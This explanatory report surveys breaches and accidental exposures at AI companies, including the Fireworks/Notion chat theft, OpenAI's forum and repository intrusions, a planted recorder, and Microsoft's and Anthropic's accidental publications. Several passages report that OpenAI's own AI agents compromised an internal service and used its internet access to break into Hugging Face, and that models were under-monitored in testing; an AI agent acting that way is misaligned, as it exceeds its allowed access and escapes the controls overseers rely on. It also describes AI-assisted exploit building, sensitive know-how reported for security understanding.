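# Security breaches and data exposures at AI companies and in AI products

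## What counts as a breach and what data AI companies hold

Companies that develop or run artificial intelligence hold a lot of other people's data, and since 2022 much of it has become accessible to outsiders. In some cases an attacker broke in. In others a company left a database open on the internet or published a file by mistake, or someone pasted their employer's confidential document into a chatbot. News reports call all of these "leaks", although the cause and the party at fault differ.

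On 9 November 2026 Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, told some customers that attackers might have copied their employees' chats with its assistant, Notion AI. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the attackers had gained access to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, but had not broken into Notion itself. Notion had been sending chats to Fireworks to be classified for Insights, a feature that shows customers how their staff use AI. The incident affected fewer than 1% of Notion's customer workspaces. Cornelißen's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) reports that Fireworks had promised by contract to keep no data, but Notion found during its investigation that data had remained there.

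### Four things called a leak

A breach is unauthorized access to systems or data. The simplest kind is an intrusion, in which someone steals a password or exploits a flaw to get into a company's computers and take data. Fireworks had two intrusions in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) attributes the first to a financially motivated criminal group and reports that the second, on 24 October, came through a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines.

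An exposure is data left where outsiders could reach it, whether or not anyone took it. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files belonging to the AI service 302.ai, including more than 144,000 chat logs, in an exposed cloud storage container, or bucket. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) has the words "stunning breach" under its headline, though nobody had confirmed any malicious access. The lack of a known theft does not rule one out, because a company can tell who opened its files only if it logged access, and only for the period the log covers.

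In an accidental publication, the company itself releases the material. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released source code this way. People can download such files without breaking into anything, and the company cannot recall the copies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents based on press articles. One of its entries, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships*, combines Anthropic's accidental publication with a hack of the recruiting start-up Mercor, so anyone who counts incidents by entry counts two different events as one. The monitor labels the entry's text as AI-generated.

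Users can also expose data by sharing it themselves. Jungco (2026), in *Public AI App Data Exposure*, treats company data shared with a public AI app as an exposure that may oblige the employer to notify someone. The AI company's defences have not failed in such a case, but the employer no longer controls who keeps the data or for how long.

### What the companies hold

An AI company, or one of its suppliers, may have any of the following:

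- conversation logs, meaning what users typed or uploaded and what the model answered;
- account and payment data, which help a fraudster write a convincing fake email or invoice;
- customers' keys to other services;
- source code for the programs around the model, where rivals can look for product plans and attackers for flaws;
- research notes and internal messages about methods, of interest mainly to competitors and governments;
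- training data, some of it written to order at considerable expense;
- personal records of the contractors who write and rate that data;
- model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Someone with a full copy and enough computers can run the model without paying its developer or accepting the developer's restrictions.

Fireworks alone held many of these types of data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the October intruders reached invoices, account balances, a few customers' keys, and fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights, but not card numbers, which Fireworks does not store. The data also included Notion's chats.

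Conversation logs differ from the other data AI companies hold because users decide what goes into them. A payment form collects a card number and an address, but users can tell a chatbot whatever they think might help. That can include a medical history, which, unlike a stolen card, cannot be replaced. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that organisations using its models handle health data, financial records, business plans and unpublished research.

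Removing names from chats helps only partly. Notion described most of the affected chats as "unattributable", meaning they had no author or workspace label and no results from tools the assistant had used. But the text itself may contain a customer's name or a draft contract, as Cornelißen pointed out. It may also contain passwords, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any they had pasted into a chat.

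### The path of one message

Suppose an employee asks Notion AI what the firm agreed with a supplier last spring. The browser encrypts the question in transit, which stops eavesdroppers from reading it, but each company that processes the text decrypts it first.

The web page may also send data to an analytics supplier, a company that measures how people use a site. These suppliers often receive no chat text. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used Mixpanel on its site for developers, and in November 2025 an attacker exported Mixpanel's records of names, email addresses, approximate locations and user IDs. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) states that no chats or keys were taken. By contrast, Notion's Insights analyzed the text itself, so its analytics copy contained the conversations.

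When an employee asks Notion's AI a question, Notion saves the question in the chat history on its own servers. It also turns the question into an embedding, a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with embeddings of the employer's pages in a database called Turbopuffer. Notion then sends the question and the best-matching pages to a model. Much more text therefore leaves Notion than the employee typed, and it may well include a document such as a supplier contract.

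The model host is the company whose computers run the model and send back the answer. It may be the model's developer or an inference provider, a firm such as Fireworks that runs other developers' models for a fee. Hosts commonly keep a log to investigate misuse. OpenAI publishes a detailed list of what its programming interface (API) stores, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* covers the same topic more briefly.

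| Where a copy stays | What it contains | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Notion's page index | Embeddings of the customer's pages | Up to 60 days after the customer deletes the page |
| Model hosts, for Notion's Free, Plus and Business plans | The customer's data as sent to the model | 30 days or fewer |
| Model hosts, for Notion's Enterprise plan | Nothing, for most models | No retention promised |
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs | May include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days by default, longer in some cases |
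| OpenAI's stored conversations and files | Whatever the customer saved there | Usually until the customer deletes them |
| OpenAI's prompt cache | Encrypted values computed from the prompt | Up to 24 hours |
| Anthropic's API systems | Inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |

Consumer products have different retention rules. In 2025, Anthropic extended retention to five years for people who let it train models on their chats (Anthropic, 2025). For business customers, OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

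Many business customers look above all for zero data retention, a promise that the host keeps neither the prompt nor the response after answering. The promise has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and some features store data regardless of the setting. If the model calls an outside tool, the tool's operator applies its own policy. Anthropic gives customers no choice about retention for its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, it keeps prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform that offers them.

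Some messages pass through additional companies. Aggregators such as OpenRouter give a developer one connection to many model hosts, and a host may forward the request again. Every company on that chain can read the whole prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test of such chains by the security company Dragos. Over several months, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own web address and a set of fake cloud keys to an empty account, so anyone who tried a key revealed which prompt they had read.

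At least three hosts showed signs of a breach, and none of them knew until Dragos told them. Thieves tried some of the stolen keys within hours. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports that the thieves had taken requests marked for zero retention at two of the three hosts. Zero retention does not prevent this, because an intruder already inside a host can copy a message while the host is answering it.

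Dragos also found cases where data was copied without an intruder. On one marketplace, which sends each request to the cheapest reseller, a reseller could switch on logging and keep customers' prompts. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, admitted that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from forwarded requests, stored them in its logs and opened some of them. Some of those requests were marked for zero retention.

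### Keys, tokens and buckets

Many intrusions at AI companies depend on secrets, which are passwords, API keys or tokens that let a program use a service or read its data. A person often has to confirm a login on a phone, but a program usually needs only the secret, so a thief who uses it looks like the program. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Uber says an intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data and that its alerts never fired.

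An API key identifies a paying or trusted program to an online service. Thieves resell stolen keys to AI models, giving buyers cheap access that is billed to the key's owner. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and Greig cites totals of up to $1 million for some victims.

An OAuth token lets one service act inside a user's account on another service without the password. When someone clicks "allow" so that a scheduling tool can read their calendar, the calendar service issues the tool a token. Anyone who steals that token has the same access as the tool. After attackers breached the sales-chat product Salesloft Drift in August 2025, the software company Elastic found that one of its email accounts had been exposed through a Drift connection, but its customer database had not been affected.

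A storage bucket's settings determine whether it is private or public. A misconfiguration is an error in such settings, not a flaw in the software. Anyone can access a public bucket without a password or key.

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a supplier they trust. The coding-tool company Cursor had issued Fireworks a key that opened a storage bucket containing recordings of coding agents at work. The recordings contained more credentials, and by David's account, following these led to a tampered extension in the marketplace where Cursor's users get add-ons. The key was therefore a possible route into the computers of Cursor's users, who may never have heard of Fireworks.

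### How incidents become public

Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from company notices. The company has the logs, so it can report details that nobody else can, but it also chooses how to describe the incident. Notion and OpenAI both stressed that their suppliers' incidents were not breaches of their own systems, and OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) makes a similar point. Such statements can be accurate and still matter little to a customer whose data was taken.

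First notices also tend to understate a breach. In early October, Fireworks reported access only to internal secrets, and a month later it added billing records, datasets and weights. Notion first heard that the intruders had taken synthetic test data, and learned four days later that they might also have taken customers' chats. By 17 November it was also reporting exposed keys to third-party services (Gonzales, 2026, *Notion Breach Fallout*). OpenAI initially described the people in the Mixpanel data as API users and added some ChatGPT users three weeks later, though it said it had notified everyone at the same time.

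Two companies' accounts of the same event may also be inconsistent. Fireworks said it had no evidence that prompts or outputs had leaked from its inference service, which stores nothing by default. Notion found chat transcripts in the stolen dataset and said that the Fireworks endpoints it used had retained data. The transcripts may have been stored elsewhere in Fireworks' systems, but neither company has explained the discrepancy. Some companies say nothing publicly. OpenRouter dropped three hosts without naming them and said that not all the affected hosts had posted a notice.

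Security researchers find problems that companies miss or prefer not to discuss. Many practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the company privately and publishing after it has fixed the flaw. But in January 2026 PromptArmor (2026) published a weakness in Notion AI while it was still open, and Notion deployed a fix that night. PromptArmor advertises a service that monitors AI suppliers below its findings, and Dragos also sells security products. Firms like these benefit from alarm. They also find mostly what they can detect from outside, such as open storage buckets, so their reports are unlikely to include a quiet theft of research notes. Their findings can still be right. In the Dragos case, the hosting company Together has posted its own notice about leaked prompts from June and July 2026, which is stronger evidence than anything Dragos could add.

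Journalists can check a company's account against other people's. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The commentary *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* argues that the companies' first account made the break-in sound like a partnership. TechCrunch later traced it to a human mistake at OpenAI. But the press favours famous names and sensational material, so a dull leak at an obscure supplier may get no coverage.

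Criminals also announce thefts, because they want a ransom or a buyer. Their figures are unverified claims, and sometimes they invent the whole theft. In June 2026 a forum user offered a large set of Notion data for sale. Pyykonen (2026), in *Security update (July '26)*, explained why Notion judged it a fabrication: the price was oddly low, the sample was full of duplicates and matched nothing in Notion's systems, and the seller had made big claims about other companies that those companies denied. Notion reached this conclusion itself, working with an outside firm it does not name, but one forum removed the post and another banned the seller.

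Regulators usually come last. They can demand documents that journalists would not get, and the European Union's data protection law requires organisations to report a personal-data breach to them within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The duty covers only personal data, so a company that loses source code or model weights containing none does not have to report the loss under that law.

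## Intrusions into the internal systems of OpenAI and other leading labs

Outsiders have got into OpenAI's internal systems at least twice. Early in 2023 a hacker copied details of its research from an employee forum, and in July 2026 three security researchers reached the repository that holds most of its code. In September 2026 staff found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room at OpenAI's offices, and prosecutors have since charged an engineer who worked there.

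### The employee forum in 2023

In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Two people described the incident anonymously to The New York Times, which published its article in July 2024. The Star reprinted it under the title *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. The article does not explain how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted or how OpenAI noticed.

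A competitor may learn from OpenAI researchers' stolen conversations which methods worked and which experiments to skip, although the conversations would not let a thief run the company's models, as a copy of the weights would. Once someone else has read these ideas, the company cannot make them secret again in the way it can replace a stolen password.

OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had not taken any information about customers or partners. In their view national security was not at risk either, since the hacker seemed to be acting privately and they knew of no link to another country's government. OpenAI did not report the theft to the FBI or to any other police force.

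The argument about customers follows the logic of breach notification laws, which mostly concern personal data. The argument about the hacker is weaker because the hacker could have had foreign ties that OpenAI didn't know about, and the FBI was better equipped to find out.

Some employees feared that China or another foreign adversary could steal the technology in the same way. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and others from taking its secrets. By his account, OpenAI's stated reason for firing him in the spring of 2024 was that he had leaked other information, but the real motive was political. He had alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before the Times published the details.

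A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, replied that OpenAI appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns, that they had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the newspaper that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. By then it had also appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, to its board and to a new Safety and Security Committee. None of this answers the question of whether OpenAI should have reported the theft. (The Times was suing OpenAI over copyright when it published the article, as it told its readers.)

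People in the industry disagreed about how much such a theft mattered. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the Times in 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm if someone else had it. In the same article, researchers and executives worried that later systems might help create bioweapons or break into government computers. On that view, the 2023 breach mattered mainly as a warning that later thefts could be more serious.

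### From a help forum to the source code in 2026

Three years later, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, researchers at the security start-up Hacktron, got into OpenAI. They published their account as *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), under the names rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. They had started looking for weaknesses at leading AI companies some months earlier, and they noticed that visitors to OpenAI's public help forum could log in with their OpenAI accounts. They suspected that anyone who controlled the forum could use that shared login to reach more important services.

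They took control of the forum through a flaw in how it handled images. The forum runs on Discourse, an open-source discussion program, which passed certain uploaded images to libheif, an open-source image library. The version in use had a bug that let a specially made image run an attacker's commands. The libheif developers had changed the faulty code the year before but had not documented the change as a security fix.

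*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) attributes the gap to Discourse, which had not applied the fix. *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces it further back to Debian, the widely used version of the Linux operating system on which Discourse built its software. Debian was still supplying the old libheif in July 2026, two months after a public notice about the flaw. OpenAI thus depended on Discourse, which depended on Debian, which in turn relied on volunteers and companies to notice which of many small code changes mattered for security.

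The second weakness was in OpenAI's sign-on system. Single sign-on lets people use one login for many services, but it can also let a break-in at one service spread to the others. According to Deutscher, the system behind employees' forum accounts also managed their access to sensitive internal systems, and OpenAI had misconfigured it. The researchers could use the forum to take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of customers and staff who logged in there.

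Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and users can connect it to other services so that it can work on their files. At least one OpenAI employee had connected it to the company's internal account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and edit code. This gave Codex permission to use GitHub, so the researchers did not have to break into it. They wrote that they could in theory have reached employees' Slack messages and emails through similar connections.

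On 23 July they asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the forum's image software, and it found that some security fixes were missing. Their first attack worked on their own copy of the forum but failed on OpenAI's, which had a standard defence that makes it hard to predict where a program keeps its data in memory. The next day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which found a way around the defence. Cornelißen reports that it built the working attack in hours instead of days.

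The researchers chose the target and guessed that they might get in through the login. Claude did the slow, specialised work, which might otherwise have deterred a small team. The project took less than 72 hours from the first discovery to reaching OpenAI's code.

### The report, the fix and the reward

Hacktron's team gained control of the forum early on the morning of 25 July, Universal Time, and reported it to OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, a few hours later. That afternoon they took over employees' accounts to show how serious the problem was. They used Codex to open one pull request, a proposal to change code, in OpenAI's main repository. They stopped at about 15:30, and at 22:49 OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side of the problem, roughly 14 hours after the first report. Discourse had a fix ready two days later. (Deutscher places these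 events in June, but Cornelißen and the researchers' hour-by-hour timeline both give July.)

The proposed change was harmless, and Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, reports that the researchers neither read OpenAI's source code nor tested how much further they could get. It is therefore unclear whether a hostile intruder could have altered OpenAI's products, since companies commonly require a colleague or an automated check to approve a change. Reading the code would have been easier than altering the products. According to Deutscher, sources told The Wall Street Journal that the repository held OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". OpenAI later said that the repository did not contain all of the company's code or any model weights.

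Hacktron sells security services, but OpenAI confirmed the fix and paid a reward, so the main facts do not depend on Hacktron's word. Only OpenAI and Discourse have the logs that might show whether anyone else had used the same route before 25 July.

OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 on 1 September. It said the money was for the flaw in its own systems, because its bounty rules explicitly excluded testing on the forum. Hacktron's access to the forum was therefore unauthorised, although the researchers meant well and reported it promptly. OpenAI had a practical reason for such a rule, since another company hosts the forum. But an attacker would have ignored the rule, and the researchers got in through the forum.

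The researchers' post is dated 13 September, and the press reported the story five days later. In November OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical findings to $172,000, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. It also partnered with Hacktron that month. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026), the two companies will examine whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services.

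### Years of warnings from staff

Reuters published an investigation into OpenAI's security on 3 November 2026, which AsiaOne republished as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees began raising concerns with top executives and the board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security, and thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive technical information fairly easily.

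Their main complaint was that each employee could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, or monorepo, so anyone with access to the code could look up details of sensitive projects they weren't involved in. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Many software companies use a monorepo because it makes working across products easier, but it also means a single stolen account exposes much more. Hacktron's team had reached the same repository through an employee's account.

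AI has also made large repositories less secure. OpenAI's was so dense and complicated that an intruder might once have struggled to find anything useful in it, but an AI agent can now search that much material.

According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), researchers could also change OpenAI's internal model-testing tools without a regular security review. The New York Times had reported related warnings in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints the opening of that article, in which two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives wanted the tests done quickly so that the models could be released on time.

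In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents compromised one of the company's internal services and then broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI denies neglecting security. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and foreign states. OpenAI said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

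The two accounts are more compatible than they appear. Employees described several years of practice, while OpenAI mostly described its present arrangements. A company can also restrict access to its most valuable projects and still let too many people read everything else. The sources are anonymous and may have left on bad terms, but there are five of them, and Hacktron's work independently supports what they said about the shared code.

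Stricter security also has drawbacks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) summarises the argument that added controls take up engineers' time and slow research, and that the relatively open exchange of ideas inside AI companies helps them recruit people and do creative work. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. DePue meant this as a criticism, but it also explains why a company might postpone acting on repeated warnings.

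According to Reuters' sources, the OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026, soon after Hacktron's report and the break-in at Hugging Face. On 2 November OpenAI announced a further round of testing, in which researchers from the security company Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. It did not say when the work would start.

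### The recording device

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI determined that someone had put it there about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted. People used the room for confidential discussions of research, product plans and dealings with governments. Reuters reported that many former employees were unsurprised when they heard about the device.

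On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors say that security cameras filmed him entering a room he had no authority to use and checking behind the television. According to a court filing that AsiaOne describes, he had also used the company's AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to meet Saudi ministers.

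Prosecutors also say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. They have not said what he might have planned to do with any recordings. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports both sides' arguments over whether to hold him before trial. The government said he was days from leaving for Saudi Arabia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. His lawyers answered that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for a stay during his paternity leave, and planned to return.

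Alfozan faces up to five years in prison on a charge of intercepting conversations or trying to. Some headlines call him an alleged spy, but prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a defence motion saying that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of either. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished.

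On 24 November a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. He was to pay half himself, and three friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked the court in early December to send him back to jail because of his ties to Saudi Arabia.

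Radar Digital points out that nobody has shown that the lax practices described in the Reuters investigation made the recording possible. A recorder behind a television would work just as well at a company with well-organised code. OpenAI said the device was sophisticated and designed to evade detection, yet staff found it within about two days, which counts in the company's favour.

The government's response also shows how attitudes have changed since 2023, when OpenAI's executives saw no need to call the FBI about stolen research discussions. In October 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, described protecting such technology as "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities".

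### The tighter controls of 2025

OpenAI had tightened its security before the 2026 incidents. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had restricted which employees could work on or discuss its most sensitive projects, a practice known internally as "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1, staff were supposed to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection, scanned fingerprints at the entrance to certain areas, and blocked unapproved connections to the internet.

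The newspaper linked the faster pace of these changes to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released a powerful model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. Restricting access to source code does little to prevent this, since anyone who can use a model can collect its answers. But the episode made OpenAI more worried about foreign competitors in general.

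Tenting limits what one disloyal or careless employee can reveal, and keeping a computer offline makes it hard to attack from a help forum. Neither protects code in a widely shared repository, and Hacktron's team got in through a real employee's account, with whatever access that employee had. The rule about internet connections also had at least one gap by July 2026. The internal service that OpenAI's agents compromised could reach the internet, and they used it to get out.

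### Why other labs appear less often

No comparably detailed public account describes an outsider getting into the research systems of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Mistral. An employee carried out the best-documented theft of secrets from another leading AI company. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

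Some attacks reach a company through software that many others use, as happened in 2026 with the programming packages TanStack and Axios. Hacktron's researchers say they traced the faulty image library to Meta and Slack, among others. That shows how widely companies shared a weakness, but not that anyone broke into them.

OpenAI may appear so often partly because it gets more scrutiny. It makes the best-known chatbot, journalists follow it closely, and many of its former employees are willing to talk. Hacktron set out to study leading AI companies but published a detailed account only of OpenAI. Hacktron's researchers may have found nothing comparable elsewhere, or they may have spent less time looking.

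The lack of reports is reasonably good evidence that some kinds of breach have not happened. A company that loses millions of customers' records usually has to notify people, and criminals who want a ransom often advertise what they have taken, so such a theft would be hard to keep quiet for years. But a spy who copies research notes has no reason to announce it, and the company may never notice or may have no legal duty to tell anyone if it does. In May 2024, the forum intrusion at OpenAI had still not been publicly reported, although the company's staff had known about it for more than a year.

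## Files, source code and keys published by mistake at Microsoft, Anthropic and elsewhere

Outsiders can document an accidental publication more easily than a theft because they can see the material themselves. In 2020 Microsoft's AI researchers published a link that gave access to 38 terabytes of private files, and the link worked for almost three years. In March 2026 Anthropic left thousands of unpublished files open to the public. Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its coding tool five days after a reporter told the company about those files.

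### A link to 38 terabytes at Microsoft

Microsoft's AI research division had a public GitHub repository with code and models for recognising images. The instructions gave an address in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for downloading the models. In June 2023 the cloud security company Wiz found, while scanning the internet for badly configured storage, that the address gave access to much more than the models. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains how this happened.

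The address contained a shared access signature, or SAS token, which builds permissions into a signed web address. Whoever creates the token chooses what visitors can do, when it expires and whether it covers a single file, a container of files or a whole storage account. Azure checks the signature but not the visitor's identity, so the link works for anyone who finds it.

Microsoft researchers published a link meant to let people read some model files, but it gave full control of the entire storage account. Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. In the backups, the security company Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

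Visitors had full control, so they could also delete or replace files. The models were in a format that can run commands when a program opens them, so an attacker could have hidden malicious code in them for other researchers to download from Microsoft. Neither company mentions any tampering in its account.

Microsoft had trouble noticing the link because the storage account was private, so an administrator who looked at its settings would have seen nothing wrong. When an employee creates this kind of token, the employee's browser fetches the account's master key and signs the token, and Azure keeps no record of it. An administrator can see such a token only when someone uses it, and only after turning on logging for that account, which costs extra.

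An administrator can cancel a token of this kind only by replacing the key that signed it, which also disables every other token signed with that key, including any that colleagues still need.

The researchers put the first link on GitHub on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone replaced it with a link valid until 2051. Wiz reported the new link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. The case became public on 18 September, after Microsoft finished an internal investigation.

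Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that it had missed an earlier chance to close the link. The company regularly rescans the full history of its public repositories for exposed secrets, and its scanner had found the link, but the result was marked as a false alarm. Microsoft says it has fixed the cause and now looks for any token that grants excessive permissions or lasts too long.

Microsoft and Wiz differ on how serious the contents were. Microsoft wrote that the data concerned two former employees and their workstations, that no customer data was exposed, and that no other internal services were at risk. It did not mention the passwords and keys that Wiz had found. The passwords may have been out of date by then, which would make both accounts accurate, but Microsoft did not say whether they were.

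Microsoft and Wiz also disagree about the technology. Microsoft said that neither Azure Storage nor the SAS feature had a vulnerability, and that people must handle these tokens as carefully as any other secret and should set them to expire within an hour. Wiz, which sells tools for finding such tokens, thinks companies should avoid using this type to share files with outsiders, and should keep public files in a separate storage account. A separate account would have limited the damage here even if every other precaution had failed. Microsoft is right that someone chose the settings, but its own researchers chose a 30-year link to a whole account, and customers who know Azure less well could easily do the same. Wiz says its scans often find tokens that last for a very long time or never expire.

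It is unclear whether anyone else found the link first, but TechTarget reports that a Wiz researcher thought practically anyone could have. The security company Trend Micro found other Microsoft tokens with excessive permissions, which affected downloads of Microsoft's PC Manager program. In response, Microsoft reminded researchers that using a token to open data that isn't theirs breaks its bounty rules, and that they can report a suspicious token without testing it. The rule protects people whose files are exposed, but researchers who follow it cannot list those files as Wiz did, so the public has to rely on Microsoft's account of what was exposed.

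### Anthropic's unpublished files

A default setting caused the first of Anthropic's two exposures in March 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that close to 3,000 files linked to Anthropic's blog were publicly accessible, though the company had never published them on its news or research pages.

Anthropic used an outside supplier's content management system, a program for preparing and publishing web pages. The system kept drafts, images and documents in one store and treated every uploaded file as public unless someone marked it private. Drafts didn't appear on the website, but anyone who knew how to query the store could list the files and download them. Staff had apparently forgotten to mark some of the files private.

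Fortune asked Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to assess the material, and told Anthropic about it on 26 March. Anthropic then blocked the public from searching the store or retrieving documents from it, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune did not report how long the files had been accessible.

Most of the files seem to have been leftovers such as banners and logos, but others were more sensitive. A draft blog post described an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, as the most capable Anthropic had trained and warned that it posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Another document covered an invitation-only retreat in Britain for the heads of large European companies, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, planned to attend. One image's title referred to an employee's parental leave.

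Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its AI tools played no part. It described the files as early drafts that did not involve customer data, its core infrastructure or its security arrangements. That seems fair for most of them, but the company had to confirm Mythos's existence earlier than planned because a draft about the model was exposed.

### How a debugging file revealed Claude Code

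On 31 March Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, a program that runs on a developer's computer and uses a Claude model to write and edit software. The release, published on npm, a public registry of code packages, included a 59.8-megabyte debugging file. By 4:23 that morning, US Eastern time, Chaofan Shou, an intern at Solayer Labs, had announced on X that the file revealed the program's source code, VentureBeat reported.

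The file was a source map. Anthropic's programmers write Claude Code in TypeScript, with descriptive names and comments that explain what each part does. Before release, a tool called a bundler combines the files and compresses them into JavaScript. It removes the comments and shortens the names, so a function named "checkPermission" might become "a". The program still works but is very hard for people to read.

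When compressed code fails, the error message gives a position in that unreadable text. A source map links each position to the original file and line so that the programmer can find the fault. *Inside Claude Code* compares it to a translation key. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* explains that source maps often also contain the full original text, including the comments. Anyone who has such a map can read the original code directly.

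Claude Code's source map also pointed to a zip archive in Anthropic's cloud storage that anyone could download. The code ran to more than 512,000 lines in about 1,900 files, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

Apple had made a similar mistake in late 2025, when it released a redesigned App Store website with its debugging files still active. Anyone with a browser could read the site's internal code.

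Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a manual deployment step that needed better automation, according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. Claude Code's bundler, Bun, makes source maps by default. NodeSource blamed a known bug in Bun, but Bun's creator, who now works for Anthropic, ruled this out because the bug affects a web server feature that Claude Code does not use.

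Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, thought someone had bypassed the normal checks. Anthropic denied this to Fortune, according to Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026). If Anthropic is right, its normal checks did not cover source maps. A simple check would be to list the files in a package before publishing it, or to have the release stop automatically if it contains a map.

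### What the code gave away

The leak revealed Claude Code's "harness", the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. Much of Claude Code's ability comes from this software, and the product had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion. The leak did not include model weights, customer data or credentials.

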